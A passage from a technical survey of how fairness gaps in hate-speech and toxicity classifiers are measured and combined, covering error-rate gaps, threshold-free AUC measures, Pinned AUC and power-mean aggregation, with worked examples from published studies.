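Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, merged groups much further. They put 85 Dutch terms for social groups into 34 short templates, such as "hug…" and "destroy…". They then sorted the terms into seven categories (nationality, skin colour, gender, sexuality, religion, age and ideology) and compared the categories with one another. "Woman" and "man" are both in the gender category, so the comparison can show that a classifier treats sentences about gender differently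 from sentences about religion, but not whether it treats women and men alike.

### Other measures of the same gap

Researchers also summarise the groups' rates in other ways. Here are six measures of the false positive gap, applied to the two examples:

| Measure | Women and men (.10, .05) | Four groups (.10, .10, .10, .20) |
|---|---|---|
| FPED | .05 | .15 |
| Largest difference between two groups | .05 | .10 |
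| Largest distance from the overall rate | .029 | .075 |
| Average difference over all pairs of groups | .05 | .05 |
| Standard deviation of the groups' rates | .025 | .043 |
| 1 − (lowest rate ÷ highest rate) | .50 | .50 |

The classifier in the right-hand column is three times as unfair as the other by FPED and twice as unfair by the largest difference, but the two are equally unfair by the average difference or the ratio.

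Fairlearn, an open-source Python toolkit, uses the largest difference by default. Its "equalized odds difference" subtracts the lowest TPR from the highest, does the same for the FPR, and returns the larger result. For the women and men this is .10. An optional setting returns the mean of the two results, .075. Another option replaces the difference between groups with the largest distance from the overall rate, which is .067. A published equalized odds difference is therefore hard to interpret without its settings.

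Measures of spread such as the standard deviation are more common when researchers swap the group named in a sentence and record how the model's score changes. *When to Invoke* (2026) measures how much language models' toxicity judgements vary in this way. All of its test sentences are hateful, so there are no false positives to count.

The equal-opportunity difference is the gap in TPR. It is the same size as the gap in FNR, so with two groups it equals FNED. The gap in flag rates also depends on the groups' base rates, so it can be in the opposite direction from the gaps in error rates, as it was for the women and men.

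In template tests the base rate is the same for every group, so the flag-rate gap has a simpler relation to the errors. Half of Bauer and colleagues' sentences are toxic whatever the term, which makes each group's flag rate the average of its TPR and FPR. Their original model had a flag-rate gap of .38 and an equalized odds difference of .53. After they retrained it in four ways on posts with swapped terms, the gaps were as follows:

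| Retraining data | Flag-rate gap | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that a language model rated as likely | .06 | .11 |
| Swaps that an LLM chose freely | .09 | .18 |
| Swaps that an LLM chose from a list | .13 | .25 |
| Swaps from a dictionary | .18 | .36 |

Each flag-rate gap is about half of the other figure, as one would expect if the FPR had become equal across groups and only the TPR still differed. The study's other results fit this explanation. After retraining, the models classified a harmless sentence nearly the same way whichever term it contained, but how they classified toxic sentences depended on the term more than before. A reader who saw only the flag-rate gap of .06 would underestimate the remaining difference in missed hate by half.

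**Distance from the groups' average.** *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) adds up distances as FPED does, but measures them from the plain average of the groups' rates. Each group then counts equally, so the four rates above give .15 whatever the group sizes. Splitting a group still raises the total.

They used this formula for accuracy, FPR and FNR, and also measured how much the model's output changes when they replace the group named in a post. These are their results, in percentage points, for a BERT classifier on Civil Comments posts that mention Black or white people:

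| Training | Accuracy gap | FPR gap | FNR gap | Change after swapping the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 |
| Causal debiasing | 0.00 | 3.90 | 7.98 | 3.83 |
| Swapped copies of the training posts | 2.35 | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 |

Causal debiasing eliminated the accuracy gap between the two groups, but the FPR gap grew almost eightfold. This can happen because extra false positives in one group can offset extra false negatives in the other. After training on swapped copies, changing the group's name barely affected the model's predictions, yet the model had the largest gaps in both error rates. Wang and colleagues found that no debiasing method improved every measure for every attribute. Reporting only one measure can therefore make several of these methods look successful.

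**Differences or ratios.** The ratio measure in the last row of the earlier table comes from *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024), which shows that it equals the difference divided by the higher rate. Since a rate cannot exceed 1, the ratio measure is never smaller than the difference. A limit on the ratio measure therefore also limits the difference, but a small difference does not guarantee a small ratio measure. With FPRs of .02 and .01, the difference is only .01, but the ratio measure is .5 because one group's harmless posts are flagged twice as often.

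Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. They asked five teams that had used differences why, and all five said they were following earlier papers. In simulations with randomly generated models, the choice mattered little for accuracy gaps but a great deal for gaps in FPR and FNR.

Czarnowska and colleagues, by contrast, warn that ratios can mislead if the underlying rates are not published, because a tiny difference between two low rates looks large and a substantial difference between two high rates looks small. In the example of women and men, the FNR gap is larger than the FPR gap by difference (.10 versus .05) but smaller by ratio (.33 versus .50). The ratio gap also changes if one counts successes instead of mistakes. FNRs of .20 and .30 give .33, whereas the corresponding TPRs of .80 and .70 give .125, even though the difference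 is .10 in both cases.

In content moderation, a platform can use the difference between two groups' false positive rates to see how many more harmless posts it wrongly flags for one group. If the rates are .02 and .01, that is 10 more per 1,000 harmless posts. Members of a group can use the ratio to compare their risk of being wrongly flagged with other people's. If researchers publish each group's rate, readers can calculate both.

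### Averaging groups before comparing them

Some studies compare only marginalised groups with a majority. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, define three such gaps for toxicity classifiers:

FPR gap = |FPR of the marginalised group − FPR of the non-marginalised group|

The TPR gap and AUC gap have the same form. If an attribute has several marginalised groups, such as Black and Asian people, Elsafoury and colleagues average their rates and compare the average with the rate for white people.

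Averaging the rates of two groups can hide a disparity. Suppose the FPR is .20 for posts about Black people, .00 for posts about Asian people and .10 for posts about white people. The average of .20 and .00 is .10, which equals the rate for posts about white people, so the gap is zero even though the classifier wrongly flags a fifth of the harmless posts about Black people. If each group has the same number of harmless posts, FPED is .20.

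The problem comes from averaging the marginalised groups' rates before comparing them with the majority's. Comparing each group with the majority first gives two gaps of .10, which average .10. Pooling the posts instead of averaging the rates does not reliably help. With 900 harmless posts about Black people and 100 about Asian people, the pooled FPR is .18 and the gap is .08, but with equal numbers of each the gap is zero again. The order doesn't matter if all the marginalised groups' rates are on the same side of the majority's, because the differences don't cancel out. For example, rates of .20 and .12, compared with a majority rate of .10, give a gap of .06 in either order.

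On their original test set, Elsafoury and colleagues found FPR gaps for ethnicity of .007, .008 and .014 for three language models. Because these gaps are averages, they could mean either that the models treated all the ethnic groups nearly alike or that they were too strict about one marginalised group and too lenient about another.

### Why the measures disagree

Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and fitted 22 measures into one scheme. A researcher using it can compare groups in pairs, compare each group with a background, or put all the groups' results into a single formula. The researcher then chooses what to compare (such as FPR, accuracy or the model's probabilities), how to compare it (such as by difference or ratio) and what to divide the total by.

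FPED takes the absolute difference between each group's FPR and that of a background, then sums the differences, so its divisor is 1. The background is the whole test set, including the group itself. If the background is instead all posts outside the group, with the other settings unchanged, the score of the four groups rises from .15 to .20, because each of the first three groups is now .033 from its background and the fourth is .10 from its own.

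Czarnowska and colleagues tested how much such choices matter in practice, using two models that classify sentiment and one that finds names in text, but no toxicity classifiers. For one sentiment model, FNED showed a clear difference for sentences about cisgender people and FPED showed none, because the model treated this group differently only in positive sentences. They also found that totals dilute a gap that affects only a few of the groups. They attribute the disagreements between measures to such differences in settings. They advise researchers to decide which question they are asking, then pick the error that matches the harm, and publish the results for each group. The sizes of their gaps may not apply to hate speech, but the explanation should, since much of it is arithmetic.

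In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) proposes a "Fairness Disagreement Index" to measure how much fairness measures conflict. The index combines how much pairs of measures differ in their rescaled values for each group and in how they rank the groups. Alsayed tested it on face verification, in which a model decides whether two photos show the same person, and grouped people by the first letter of their names rather than by demographic attributes. The index is 0 when the measures agree perfectly. It ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 for one model and from .99 to 1.05 for another, and Alsayed concludes that the measures conflict substantially.

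The study's own figures for four groups, at one threshold, suggest otherwise:

| First letter | Accuracy | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | .90 | .05 | .03 |
| G–L | .88 | .06 | .04 |
| M–R | .85 | .08 | .05 |
| S–Z | .83 | .10 | .06 |

All three measures rank the groups in the same order from best to worst, but the published formula does not account for high accuracy being good and high error rates being bad. When the raw numbers are ranked, accuracy and FPR appear to order the groups in opposite ways, and the index for this table is about .91. Replacing accuracy with the share of wrong answers lowers the index to about .02. Much of the reported disagreement may therefore be an artefact of the formula.

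Alsayed's other evidence of conflict does not depend on the index. As the threshold for declaring a match rose, the gap in FPR shrank towards zero, while the gap in FNR grew towards one.

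## Can a gap be measured without choosing a threshold?

Yes, a gap can be measured without a threshold by comparing the classifier's scores instead of its flags. When a platform moves its threshold, a gap in error rates between two groups can vanish or change direction, even though every post keeps the same score.

Suppose a classifier gives five harmless posts about women scores of .10, .20, .30, .55 and .60, and five harmless posts about men scores of .10, .20, .30, .40 and .85.

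| Threshold | FPR, women | FPR, men | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| .35 | .40 | .40 | neither |
| .50 | .40 | .20 | women |
| .70 | 0 | .20 | men |
| .90 | 0 | 0 | neither |

Neither .50 nor .70 is obviously the right threshold, but a researcher who tests only at .50 will conclude that the classifier is too strict about women, and one who tests only at .70 will conclude the opposite.

Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed five measures that need no threshold. Their groups are the people a comment mentions, not the people who wrote it, as Vasserman points out in *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides on the same project. The formulas work equally well for groups of authors.

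### Three AUCs

The ordinary AUC compares all hateful posts with all harmless ones. Borkan and colleagues split the test posts by label and by whether they belong to the group or to the background data, meaning all test posts outside the group. They then compute an AUC for three combinations:

Subgroup AUC = P(hateful post in the group > harmless post in the group)

BPSN AUC = P(hateful background post > harmless post in the group)

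BNSP AUC = P(hateful post in the group > harmless background post)

P is the probability that the post named first has the higher score, and a tie counts as half.

- **Subgroup AUC** falls when the classifier confuses hateful and harmless posts within the group. Even a threshold chosen specially for this group would then produce mistakes.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) falls when harmless posts in the group score as high as hateful posts elsewhere. A threshold that suits the background will then cause false positives in the group.
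- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) falls when hateful posts in the group score as low as harmless posts elsewhere. The likely result is false negatives in the group.

### Two Average Equality Gaps

The other two measures compare posts that have the same label:

Positive AEG = ½ − P(hateful background post > hateful post in the group)

Negative AEG = ½ − P(harmless background post > harmless post in the group)

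"Positive" and "negative" refer here to the posts' labels, not to the sign of the result. Either Average Equality Gap (AEG) ranges from −.5 to .5. It is above zero if the group's posts tend to score higher than comparable background posts, and below zero if they tend to score lower.

The name comes from a second definition of the same quantity. At a given threshold, the equality gap is the difference between the group's true positive rate and the background's. Plotting the two rates against each other at every threshold gives a curve, and the area between that curve and the diagonal is the average gap. Borkan and colleagues call the two definitions equivalent, but their area formula subtracts in the other order, which gives the opposite sign. Their published results follow the probability formula above.

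Eight invented posts are enough to calculate all five measures:

| | Harmless posts | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Group | .40, .60 | .70, .90 |
| Background | .10, .30 | .55, .80 |

Within the group, both hateful posts outscore both harmless ones, so the Subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC is .75, because in one of the four pairs a harmless post in the group (.60) outscores a hateful background post (.55). A hateful background post outscores a hateful post in the group in one of four pairs, so the positive AEG is .25. No harmless background post outscores a harmless post in the group, so the negative AEG is .50, its maximum.

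The BPSN AUC reflects a practical tradeoff in choosing a threshold. A threshold of .50 wrongly flags one of the group's harmless posts, and a threshold of .65 avoids that error but misses a hateful background post.

All five measures depend only on the order of the scores. If the provider squared every score, the measures would stay the same, but the FPR and FNR at a threshold of .50 might change greatly.

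### What the measures pick up and what they miss

Borkan and colleagues simulated seven ways in which a group's scores can differ from the background's:

| Case | The group's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | slightly higher | 1.0 | .99 | 1.0 | .42 | .42 |
| B | much higher | 1.0 | .76 | 1.0 | .50 | .50 |
| C | as in B, but mostly hateful posts | 1.0 | .76 | 1.0 | .50 | .50 |
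| D | much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | .77 | −.50 | −.50 |
| E | hateful and harmless closer together | .93 | .99 | .99 | −.48 | .48 |
| F | more spread out, without overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −.02 | .02 |
| G | more spread out, with overlap | .92 | .98 | .97 | .03 | −.03 |

In case A, the classifier consistently scores the group's posts higher, but the three AUCs are almost perfect because one threshold can still separate hateful from harmless posts in both the group and the background. Only the AEGs show the shift. Whether it matters depends on the platform's threshold. At the ideal threshold, the shift causes almost no mistakes, but a stricter platform with a lower threshold would wrongly flag more of the group's posts.

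AEGs don't measure the size of a shift well. An AEG reaches .50 when every post in the group scores higher than every background post with the same label, and it stays there even if the scores move further apart. It is therefore almost as high in case A, where a good threshold exists, as in case B, where none does. The BPSN AUC differs clearly between the two cases.

Case B also shows that comparing the groups' own AUCs is not enough. If each AUC covers only one group's posts, the AUC gap that Elsafoury and colleagues use can be zero, because the classifier ranks the posts within each group perfectly. The disparity appears only when a platform applies one threshold to everyone.

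None of the five measures reveals the wider spread in case F. Suppose three harmless background posts score .24, .25 and .26, three harmless posts in the group score .05, .25 and .45, and every hateful post scores above .50. All three AUCs are 1. The negative AEG is 0, because the group's high and low scores balance out. But a threshold of .40 flags a third of the group's harmless posts and none of the background's. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that some applications will need more sensitive measures.

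### Why Pinned AUC was abandoned

Dixon and colleagues had earlier used Pinned AUC, a single threshold-free number for each group. It is the ordinary AUC computed on a test set made up half of the group's posts and half of a random sample of all posts.

Largely the same researchers then withdrew their support for it. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, show that it is a weighted average of four AUCs:

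Pinned AUC = *w*₁ × AUC of the random sample + *w*₂ × Subgroup AUC + *w*₃ × BPSN AUC + *w*₄ × BNSP AUC

Each AUC's weight is the share of the mixture's hateful–harmless pairs that AUC covers, so the weights depend on how many of the group's posts are hateful.

In the example of the eight invented posts, the Pinned AUC changes with the share of the group's posts that are hateful, even though the classifier treats those posts in the same way. For simplicity, suppose the random sample contains only background posts, half of them hateful. If half of the group's posts are also hateful, each weight is .25 and the Pinned AUC is (1 + 1 + .75 + 1) ÷ 4, or about .94. If 80% are hateful and the pattern of scores stays the same, the group has fewer harmless posts, so *w*₃ falls to .11 and the Pinned AUC rises to .97. If only 20% are hateful, *w*₃ is .44 and the Pinned AUC drops to .89.

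Borkan and colleagues produced the same effect with an early version of Perspective. Their test set contained 1,514 template sentences with the word "gay", half of them toxic. They removed a random half of the harmless ones and averaged the results over 100 such draws. The Pinned AUC for "gay" rose from .87 to .91, which made the model look fairer although it had not changed. Real data are rarely balanced. In the comments they collected for their other study, 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexual people.

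Balancing the test set corrects the weights in Pinned AUC, but the score still loses detail. On the original, balanced sentences, the Pinned AUC for "homosexual" was .85, which looks tolerable, while the BPSN AUC was .43. Hartmann and colleagues used Pinned AUC in their audit of five moderation services, on data with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts for each group. This balance avoided the distortion, but the researchers also needed the groups' FPRs and FNRs to tell whether a service was too strict or too lenient.

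### Two versions of Perspective API

In 2019, Borkan and colleagues used the five measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model, TOXICITY@1, with a later one, TOXICITY@6. Jigsaw had trained the later model with extra harmless text, as Dixon and colleagues had done in their experiment. The comparison began with the same 77,000 template sentences. These are some of the results:

| Term | BPSN AUC, @1 | BPSN AUC, @6 | Negative AEG, @1 | Negative AEG, @6 |
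|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | .43 | .91 | .50 | .45 |
| gay | .57 | .84 | .48 | .47 |
| lesbian | .67 | .98 | .47 | .41 |
| transgender | .93 | .99 | .41 | .32 |
| bisexual | .97 | .99 | .35 | .41 |

The first model's BPSN AUC of .43 is worse than chance. In most pairs of a harmless sentence containing the word "homosexual" and a toxic sentence without it, the model gave the harmless sentence the higher score. Its Subgroup AUC for the same word was .98, so it could tell toxic from harmless sentences when both contained the word. The later model correctly ranked far more of the pairs in which only the harmless sentence contained it.

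The negative AEGs changed much less. The value of .47 for "gay" means that a harmless sentence with this word still scored higher than a harmless sentence with another term in 97% of pairs. The later model reduced the shift enough to avoid confusing many harmless sentences with toxic ones, but not enough to give harmless sentences similar scores regardless of the term they contained.

Borkan and colleagues then collected 1.8 million real comments from online forums. Crowdworkers labeled the toxicity of all of them and the identities mentioned in 450,000. The two versions differed much less on these comments than on the templates. The newer version did better for most groups on comments under 100 characters, but not for Black or Asian people, whose identity terms had received no extra harmless training text. Across comments of all lengths, it differed little from the older version. Vasserman's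 slides describe the template results as "real improvement" and the results on real comments as "mixed".

Length probably explains much of the difference. The original training data was most unbalanced for short comments, so Jigsaw added most of the extra text at those lengths. Template sentences are also short, and they contain the terms whose imbalance the extra text was meant to correct, so the correction was likely to work best on them.

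The problem also returned in other languages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes a test on about 2 million template sentences in 12 languages. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was .5 or lower. The test used a smaller version of the model that Jigsaw had launched for ten languages in December 2021.

As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running but will close at the end of the month, and Jigsaw is not directly helping users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can combine these scores with the datasets' labels to compute new AUCs, but they will not be able to test the service on new sentences after it closes.

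The three AUCs are still in use. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) applies them to language models compressed by storing their parameters less precisely, and combines the groups' results with a power mean, a type of average.

Researchers can also get graded scores from language models that normally answer in words, by reading the probability the model assigns to each permitted label. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this with eight open models in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They found that the group a post targeted affected the models' hate-speech detection more than the political persona the prompt assigned.

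### Deployed systems do have a threshold

A platform that deletes posts has to choose a threshold, and its users experience only the mistakes made at that threshold. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) raises this objection to AUC in general, arguing that most language systems must eventually make yes-or-no decisions and that a good threshold may be harder to find for some models than for others.

In the audit of moderation services, Perspective had a higher AUC than Amazon's service (.829 versus .792) on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset whose hateful posts mostly avoid slurs. But at the thresholds used in the audit, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful posts, while Amazon's service missed 52%.

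The objection applies to fairness as well. In the example of posts about women and men at the start of this section, the negative AEG is zero because a random harmless post about women is equally likely to score above or below one about men. Yet the FPR is higher for women at a threshold of .50 and higher for men at .70.

An AUC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) explains that if two groups have equal AUCs, their curves must cross somewhere, so the groups' error rates match at some threshold. But equal AUCs do not show which threshold that is, or whether anyone would want to use it. Borkan and colleagues prove a similar result for their own measure, the positive AEG. The group and the background have the same true positive rate for at least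 one threshold between 0 and 1 if the positive AEG is zero.

Vogel and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that lends to people whose scores exceed a threshold. People who would repay are as likely to outscore someone who would not in one group as in the other, so the BNSP AUCs are equal. At a threshold of .72, the bank rejects 20% of the good borrowers in each group, but it also accepts about a quarter of the bad ones, which it may not be able to afford. If it raises the threshold to .85, it rejects 30% of the good borrowers in one group and 60% in the other. A platform that deletes only the highest-scoring posts is in a similar position to the bank at the higher threshold, because only a small part of the curve is relevant.

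*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) identifies a related problem for systems with limited capacity, such as a platform with few human reviewers. One algorithm can have the higher AUC because it does well at thresholds nobody will use, while another does better at every realistic threshold.

Vogel and colleagues propose comparing groups over the range of thresholds that people will use. They tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A model trained to equalize the BPSN AUCs of African-American and other defendants still made slightly more errors against African-Americans who did not reoffend when the threshold was in the top quarter of scores, where a court might set it for denying bail. They then penalized differences between the groups' scores at two points in that range. This made the groups' curves almost identical throughout the range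 and lowered the overall AUC only slightly.

A researcher who only wants to measure a gap can more simply calculate each group's FPR and FNR at several thresholds across the range. For the posts about women and men, thresholds from .50 to .70 would reveal an FPR gap of .20 in each direction, which neither the AEG nor a test at one threshold shows.

Threshold-free measures are still useful, because the threshold is often unknown or unstable. Moderation services return scores to many customers, who choose their own thresholds, and a provider can change what a score means by retraining the model. Hartmann and colleagues, in their review of Perspective's use in research, report that the number of prompts labelled toxic in a well-known set fell by 49% when researchers rescored it with a later version of the service. A gap measured at .70 before such an update may be a poor guide to the gap at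 .70 afterwards. AUCs and AEGs are better for finding where a model misorders posts, while error rates at the thresholds in use are better for finding whom its mistakes affect.

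## How are the gaps combined into one score?

There is no standard formula for combining several gaps into one score. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) lists nine ways researchers have combined results across groups, and three ways they have combined results across classes, such as hateful and harmless posts. That allows 27 pairings, not counting the ways to combine attributes such as gender and age. The paper handles several attributes by crossing them into intersectional groups, such as older women, and does not propose an average across attributes.

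A common alternative is to keep the attributes separate, calculate a gap for each one and average the gaps.

### From groups to an average

The calculation has three steps:

1. **Combine the groups.** For each attribute, add up the groups' distances from the overall rate. This gives one FPED and one FNED per attribute.
2. **Combine the error types.** Add FPED and FNED to get the attribute's SUM-ED.
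3. **Combine the attributes.** Add up the SUM-EDs and divide by the number of attributes.

As a formula:

across-attribute average = (1/*A*) Σ SUM-ED*ₐ*

*A* is the number of attributes and SUM-ED*ₐ* is the total for attribute *a*. Researchers read a lower average as fairer.

If every attribute has two groups, SUM-ED is the difference in FPR plus the difference in FNR, so it ranges from 0 to 2. An average SUM-ED of .10 therefore means that the gap per error rate averages about 5 percentage points.

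Attributes with more groups count for more in the combined score. Suppose women and men have FPRs of .05 and .15, and four equally large countries have FPRs of .05, .05, .15 and .15. The largest difference between groups is .10 for both attributes, but FPED is .10 for gender and .20 for country. Dividing each FPED by its number of groups gives .05 for both. The result is called normalised FPED (nFPED), and nFNED is the equivalent for false negatives.

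The normalised score still depends on the number of groups. In the earlier example of four groups with FPRs of .10, .10, .10 and .20, nFPED is .0375. If a researcher splits the last group into two halves that both have an FPR of .20, nFPED rises to .045. Normalised and ordinary values also have different scales. With two groups, nFPED is half the difference between their FPRs.

### Four classifiers on English tweets

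Huang and colleagues used two groups for every attribute, so their results need no normalising. They tested four classifiers on the English part of their Twitter corpus and published a SUM-ED for each attribute, but no average. Adding the last column takes only a few sums:

| Classifier | Age | Gender | Country | Ethnicity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | .163 | .079 | .079 | .075 | .099 |
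| Convolutional neural network (CNN) | .135 | .074 | .090 | .036 | .084 |
| Recurrent neural network (RNN) | .159 | .068 | .085 | .071 | .096 |
| BERT | .016 | .016 | .007 | .012 | .013 |

BERT, a pretrained language model that the researchers fine-tuned, has by far the lowest average in English, but it could barely tell hateful tweets from harmless ones (its AUC was .581). The CNN has the next lowest, and the logistic regression and the RNN are only .003 apart. Huang and colleagues describe the RNN as generally the better and more stable classifier on fairness, but they were judging all five languages, not just English.

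Each of the 16 English totals equals the sum of its FNED and FPED. The Spanish gender total is .10 too high. An error of that size would add .025 to a four-attribute average, which is more than the .015 difference between the CNN and the logistic regression.

### How the recipe changes the ranking

The same published figures give different rankings when a researcher combines them differently:

| Recipe | Logistic regression | CNN | RNN | BERT |
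|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average SUM-ED | .099 | .084 | .096 | .013 |
| Average FPED | .067 | .058 | .074 | .008 |
| Average FNED | .032 | .026 | .022 | .005 |
| Largest SUM-ED | .163 | .135 | .159 | .016 |
| Largest single FPED or FNED | .104 | .083 | .118 | .012 |

Among the classifiers other than BERT, the RNN is the least fair by FPED and the fairest by FNED. It wrongly flags harmless tweets at quite different rates for different groups, but it misses hateful tweets at similar rates. Someone choosing the fairest classifier by only one of these measures would therefore reject or pick the RNN depending on which measure they used.

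**Weights for the error types.** SUM-ED gives FPED and FNED equal weight, which ranks the RNN second of the three models. The RNN ranks worst if FPED gets more than about 59% of the weight, and best if FPED gets less than about 21%.

One could set the weights by how common each kind of post is. In the English corpus 63% of the tweets are harmless, so FPED gets a weight of .63 and FNED .37. The scores are then .055 for the RNN, .054 for the logistic regression and .046 for the CNN, which puts the RNN narrowly last. On a platform where 1% of posts are hateful, FPED would get 99% of the weight and the RNN would be clearly last. But these weights count a wrongly flagged post and a missed hateful post as equally bad. A platform that considers missed threats far worse than wrongly deleted jokes would give FNED more weight than the share of hateful posts.

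The plain average gives age, gender, country and ethnicity a quarter of the weight each. The logistic regression has a larger SUM-ED than the RNN for every attribute except country, so their ranking would reverse if country got slightly more than half of the weight and the other three shared the rest equally.

Leaving out an attribute gives it a weight of zero. This can matter a great deal, as Huang and colleagues' Portuguese results illustrate:

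| Classifier | Age | Gender | Country | Ethnicity | Average | Average without country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | .129 | .031 | .232 | .089 | .120 | .083 |
| RNN | .124 | .182 | .026 | .128 | .115 | .145 |

The RNN and CNN are almost equal when the average includes country, but the RNN looks far less fair when country is left out. These figures are rough because the Portuguese test set has fewer than 300 tweets, but dropping an attribute can change an average whatever the size of the test set. Italian and Polish averages are also not comparable with English ones, because Huang and colleagues' results for Italian and Polish cover only age and gender.

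Researchers can also weight groups within an attribute, and Han and colleagues mention work that gives larger groups more weight. This makes the score closer to the experience of a typical user, but a classifier can then be very unfair to a small minority and still get a good score. Han and colleagues' formula for a weighted mean needs a correction, because it divides by the number of values even though the weights already add up to 1. Four equal gaps of .10 would come out as .025 instead of .10.

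A researcher who worries most about the worst disparity can report the largest gap instead of an average. In English, the age gap is the largest for each of the first three classifiers. Ranking the classifiers by their largest SUM-ED puts the logistic regression last, while ranking them by their largest single FPED or FNED puts the RNN last. Either score would stay the same if every smaller gap disappeared, so neither reflects progress on the other attributes.

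Taking a maximum also means that the order of the steps can change the score. Suppose a classifier has an FPED of .10 and an FNED of 0 for gender, and an FPED of 0 and an FNED of .10 for age. Taking the larger value for each attribute and then averaging gives .10. Averaging each error type over the attributes first and then taking the larger average gives .05. The order doesn't affect the score when every step is a sum or a plain average.

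### Power means

Between the plain average and the largest gap lies a whole family of averages, known as power means or generalised means. To calculate one, raise each value to a power *p*, average the results and then undo the power:

power mean = [(*v*₁*ᵖ* + … + *v*ₙ*ᵖ*) ÷ *n*]^(1/*p*)

A higher *p* gives more influence to the large values and a lower *p* to the small ones. Here are five power means of the same two gaps, .01 and .30:

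| *p* | Name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | .010 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | .019 |
| 1 | Plain mean | .155 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | .212 |
| +∞ | Maximum | .300 |

Whether *p* should be high or low depends on what the values measure. Han and colleagues distinguish scores, gaps and ratios. A score is a group's own result, such as its AUC. A gap is the group's distance from the average, and a ratio is the group's result divided by the average. They advise choosing *p* so that worse-off groups have more influence. These groups have low scores but large gaps, so *p* should be low for scores and high for gaps.

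Jigsaw's competition on unintended bias in toxicity classifiers used a power mean of scores with *p* = −5. Suppose a classifier's AUCs for four groups are .90, .90, .90 and .60. Their plain mean is .825. To get the power mean, first raise each AUC to the power −5, which gives 1.69 for each .90 and 12.86 for .60. The average of these four values is 4.49, and raising that average to the power −1/5 gives a power mean of .74.

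The group with the AUC of .60 supplies 72% of the sum, so improving the classifier for that group raises the score most. If its AUC rises to .70, the power mean rises from .74 to .82. If one of the other AUCs rises from .90 to 1 instead, the power mean rises by less than .01. The plain mean rises by .025 in both cases. Competitors therefore had a strong reason to work on the groups their models handled worst.

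A power mean of AUCs measures how well a classifier performs overall as well as how unequal its performance is across groups. If all four groups have an AUC of .60, the power mean is .60, and if all four have .80, it is .80. An average of gaps would be zero in both cases. A higher power mean of AUCs is better, while a higher average gap is worse.

### The harmonic mean

Chen, Risius and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, combine the two error types with a harmonic mean, which they call harmonic fairness (HF):

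HF = 2 × nFPED × nFNED ÷ (nFPED + nFNED)

They chose the harmonic mean because they consider both kinds of error equally important. But the harmonic mean is a power mean with *p* = −1, so it gives more influence to the smaller gap. For gaps of .01 and .30 it is .019, and it would still be below .02 if the larger gap were 1, because the harmonic mean of two numbers can never be more than twice the smaller one. A classifier with two gaps of .02 scores .02, so it is rated slightly less fair than the classifier with the gap of .30.

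The harmonic mean works well for the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with the true positive rate. Higher is better for both, and the harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so a classifier can't make up for a terrible value with an excellent one. Lower is better for gaps, so the same formula lets a small gap make up for a large one.

Chen and colleagues' own results contain an example. Their method, GetFair, tries to remove information about the people a post discusses before the classifier judges it. They wanted it to work for groups that were absent from its training data. In one test, they trained it and five other debiasing methods on comments about seven groups, such as men, Muslims and white people, and tested them on comments about women and Black people. The plain means in the last column are calculated from the published gaps:

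| Method | nFPED | nFNED | Harmonic mean | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | .0011 | .0569 | .0023 | .029 |
| THSD | .0013 | .0838 | .0026 | .043 |
| FairReprogram | .0046 | .0878 | .0087 | .046 |
| FEAG | .0060 | .0861 | .0112 | .046 |
| LWBC | .0202 | .0671 | .0311 | .044 |
| SAM | .1614 | .1538 | .1575 | .158 |

LWBC is 12 times as unfair as THSD by the harmonic mean, but the two are almost equal by the arithmetic mean, and LWBC has the smaller gap in missed hate. The harmonic mean also gives THSD and GetFair almost the same score, although THSD's gap in missed hate is nearly 50% larger than GetFair's.

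GetFair has the smallest gaps in both false positives and false negatives, so its first place does not depend on the formula. In another test on the same data, the harmonic mean understates its lead over FEAG. FEAG scores .0051 and GetFair .0042, but FEAG's nFNED is about four times as high (.0358 against .0087). Chen and colleagues point out that THSD and FEAG have much larger gaps in false negatives than in false positives, which the HF column alone does not show.

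The harmonic mean would also change the English ranking. Taking the harmonic mean of FPED and FNED for each attribute and then averaging over the attributes gives .043 for the logistic regression, .035 for the CNN and .033 for the RNN. The RNN moves from second place to first among these three because its FPED and FNED differ the most.

### Averaging results from different classifiers

An average of gaps across attributes describes a classifier only if all the gaps were measured on that classifier and in the same language. Published tables do not always show whether they were.

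Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, present an open-source toolkit that reduces gaps by giving each group its own threshold. If a person's group is unknown, a second classifier guesses it. They tested the toolkit on the Multilingual Twitter Corpus with BERT, and measured the difference between the two groups' true positive rates, which equals FNED. The figures are in percentage points:

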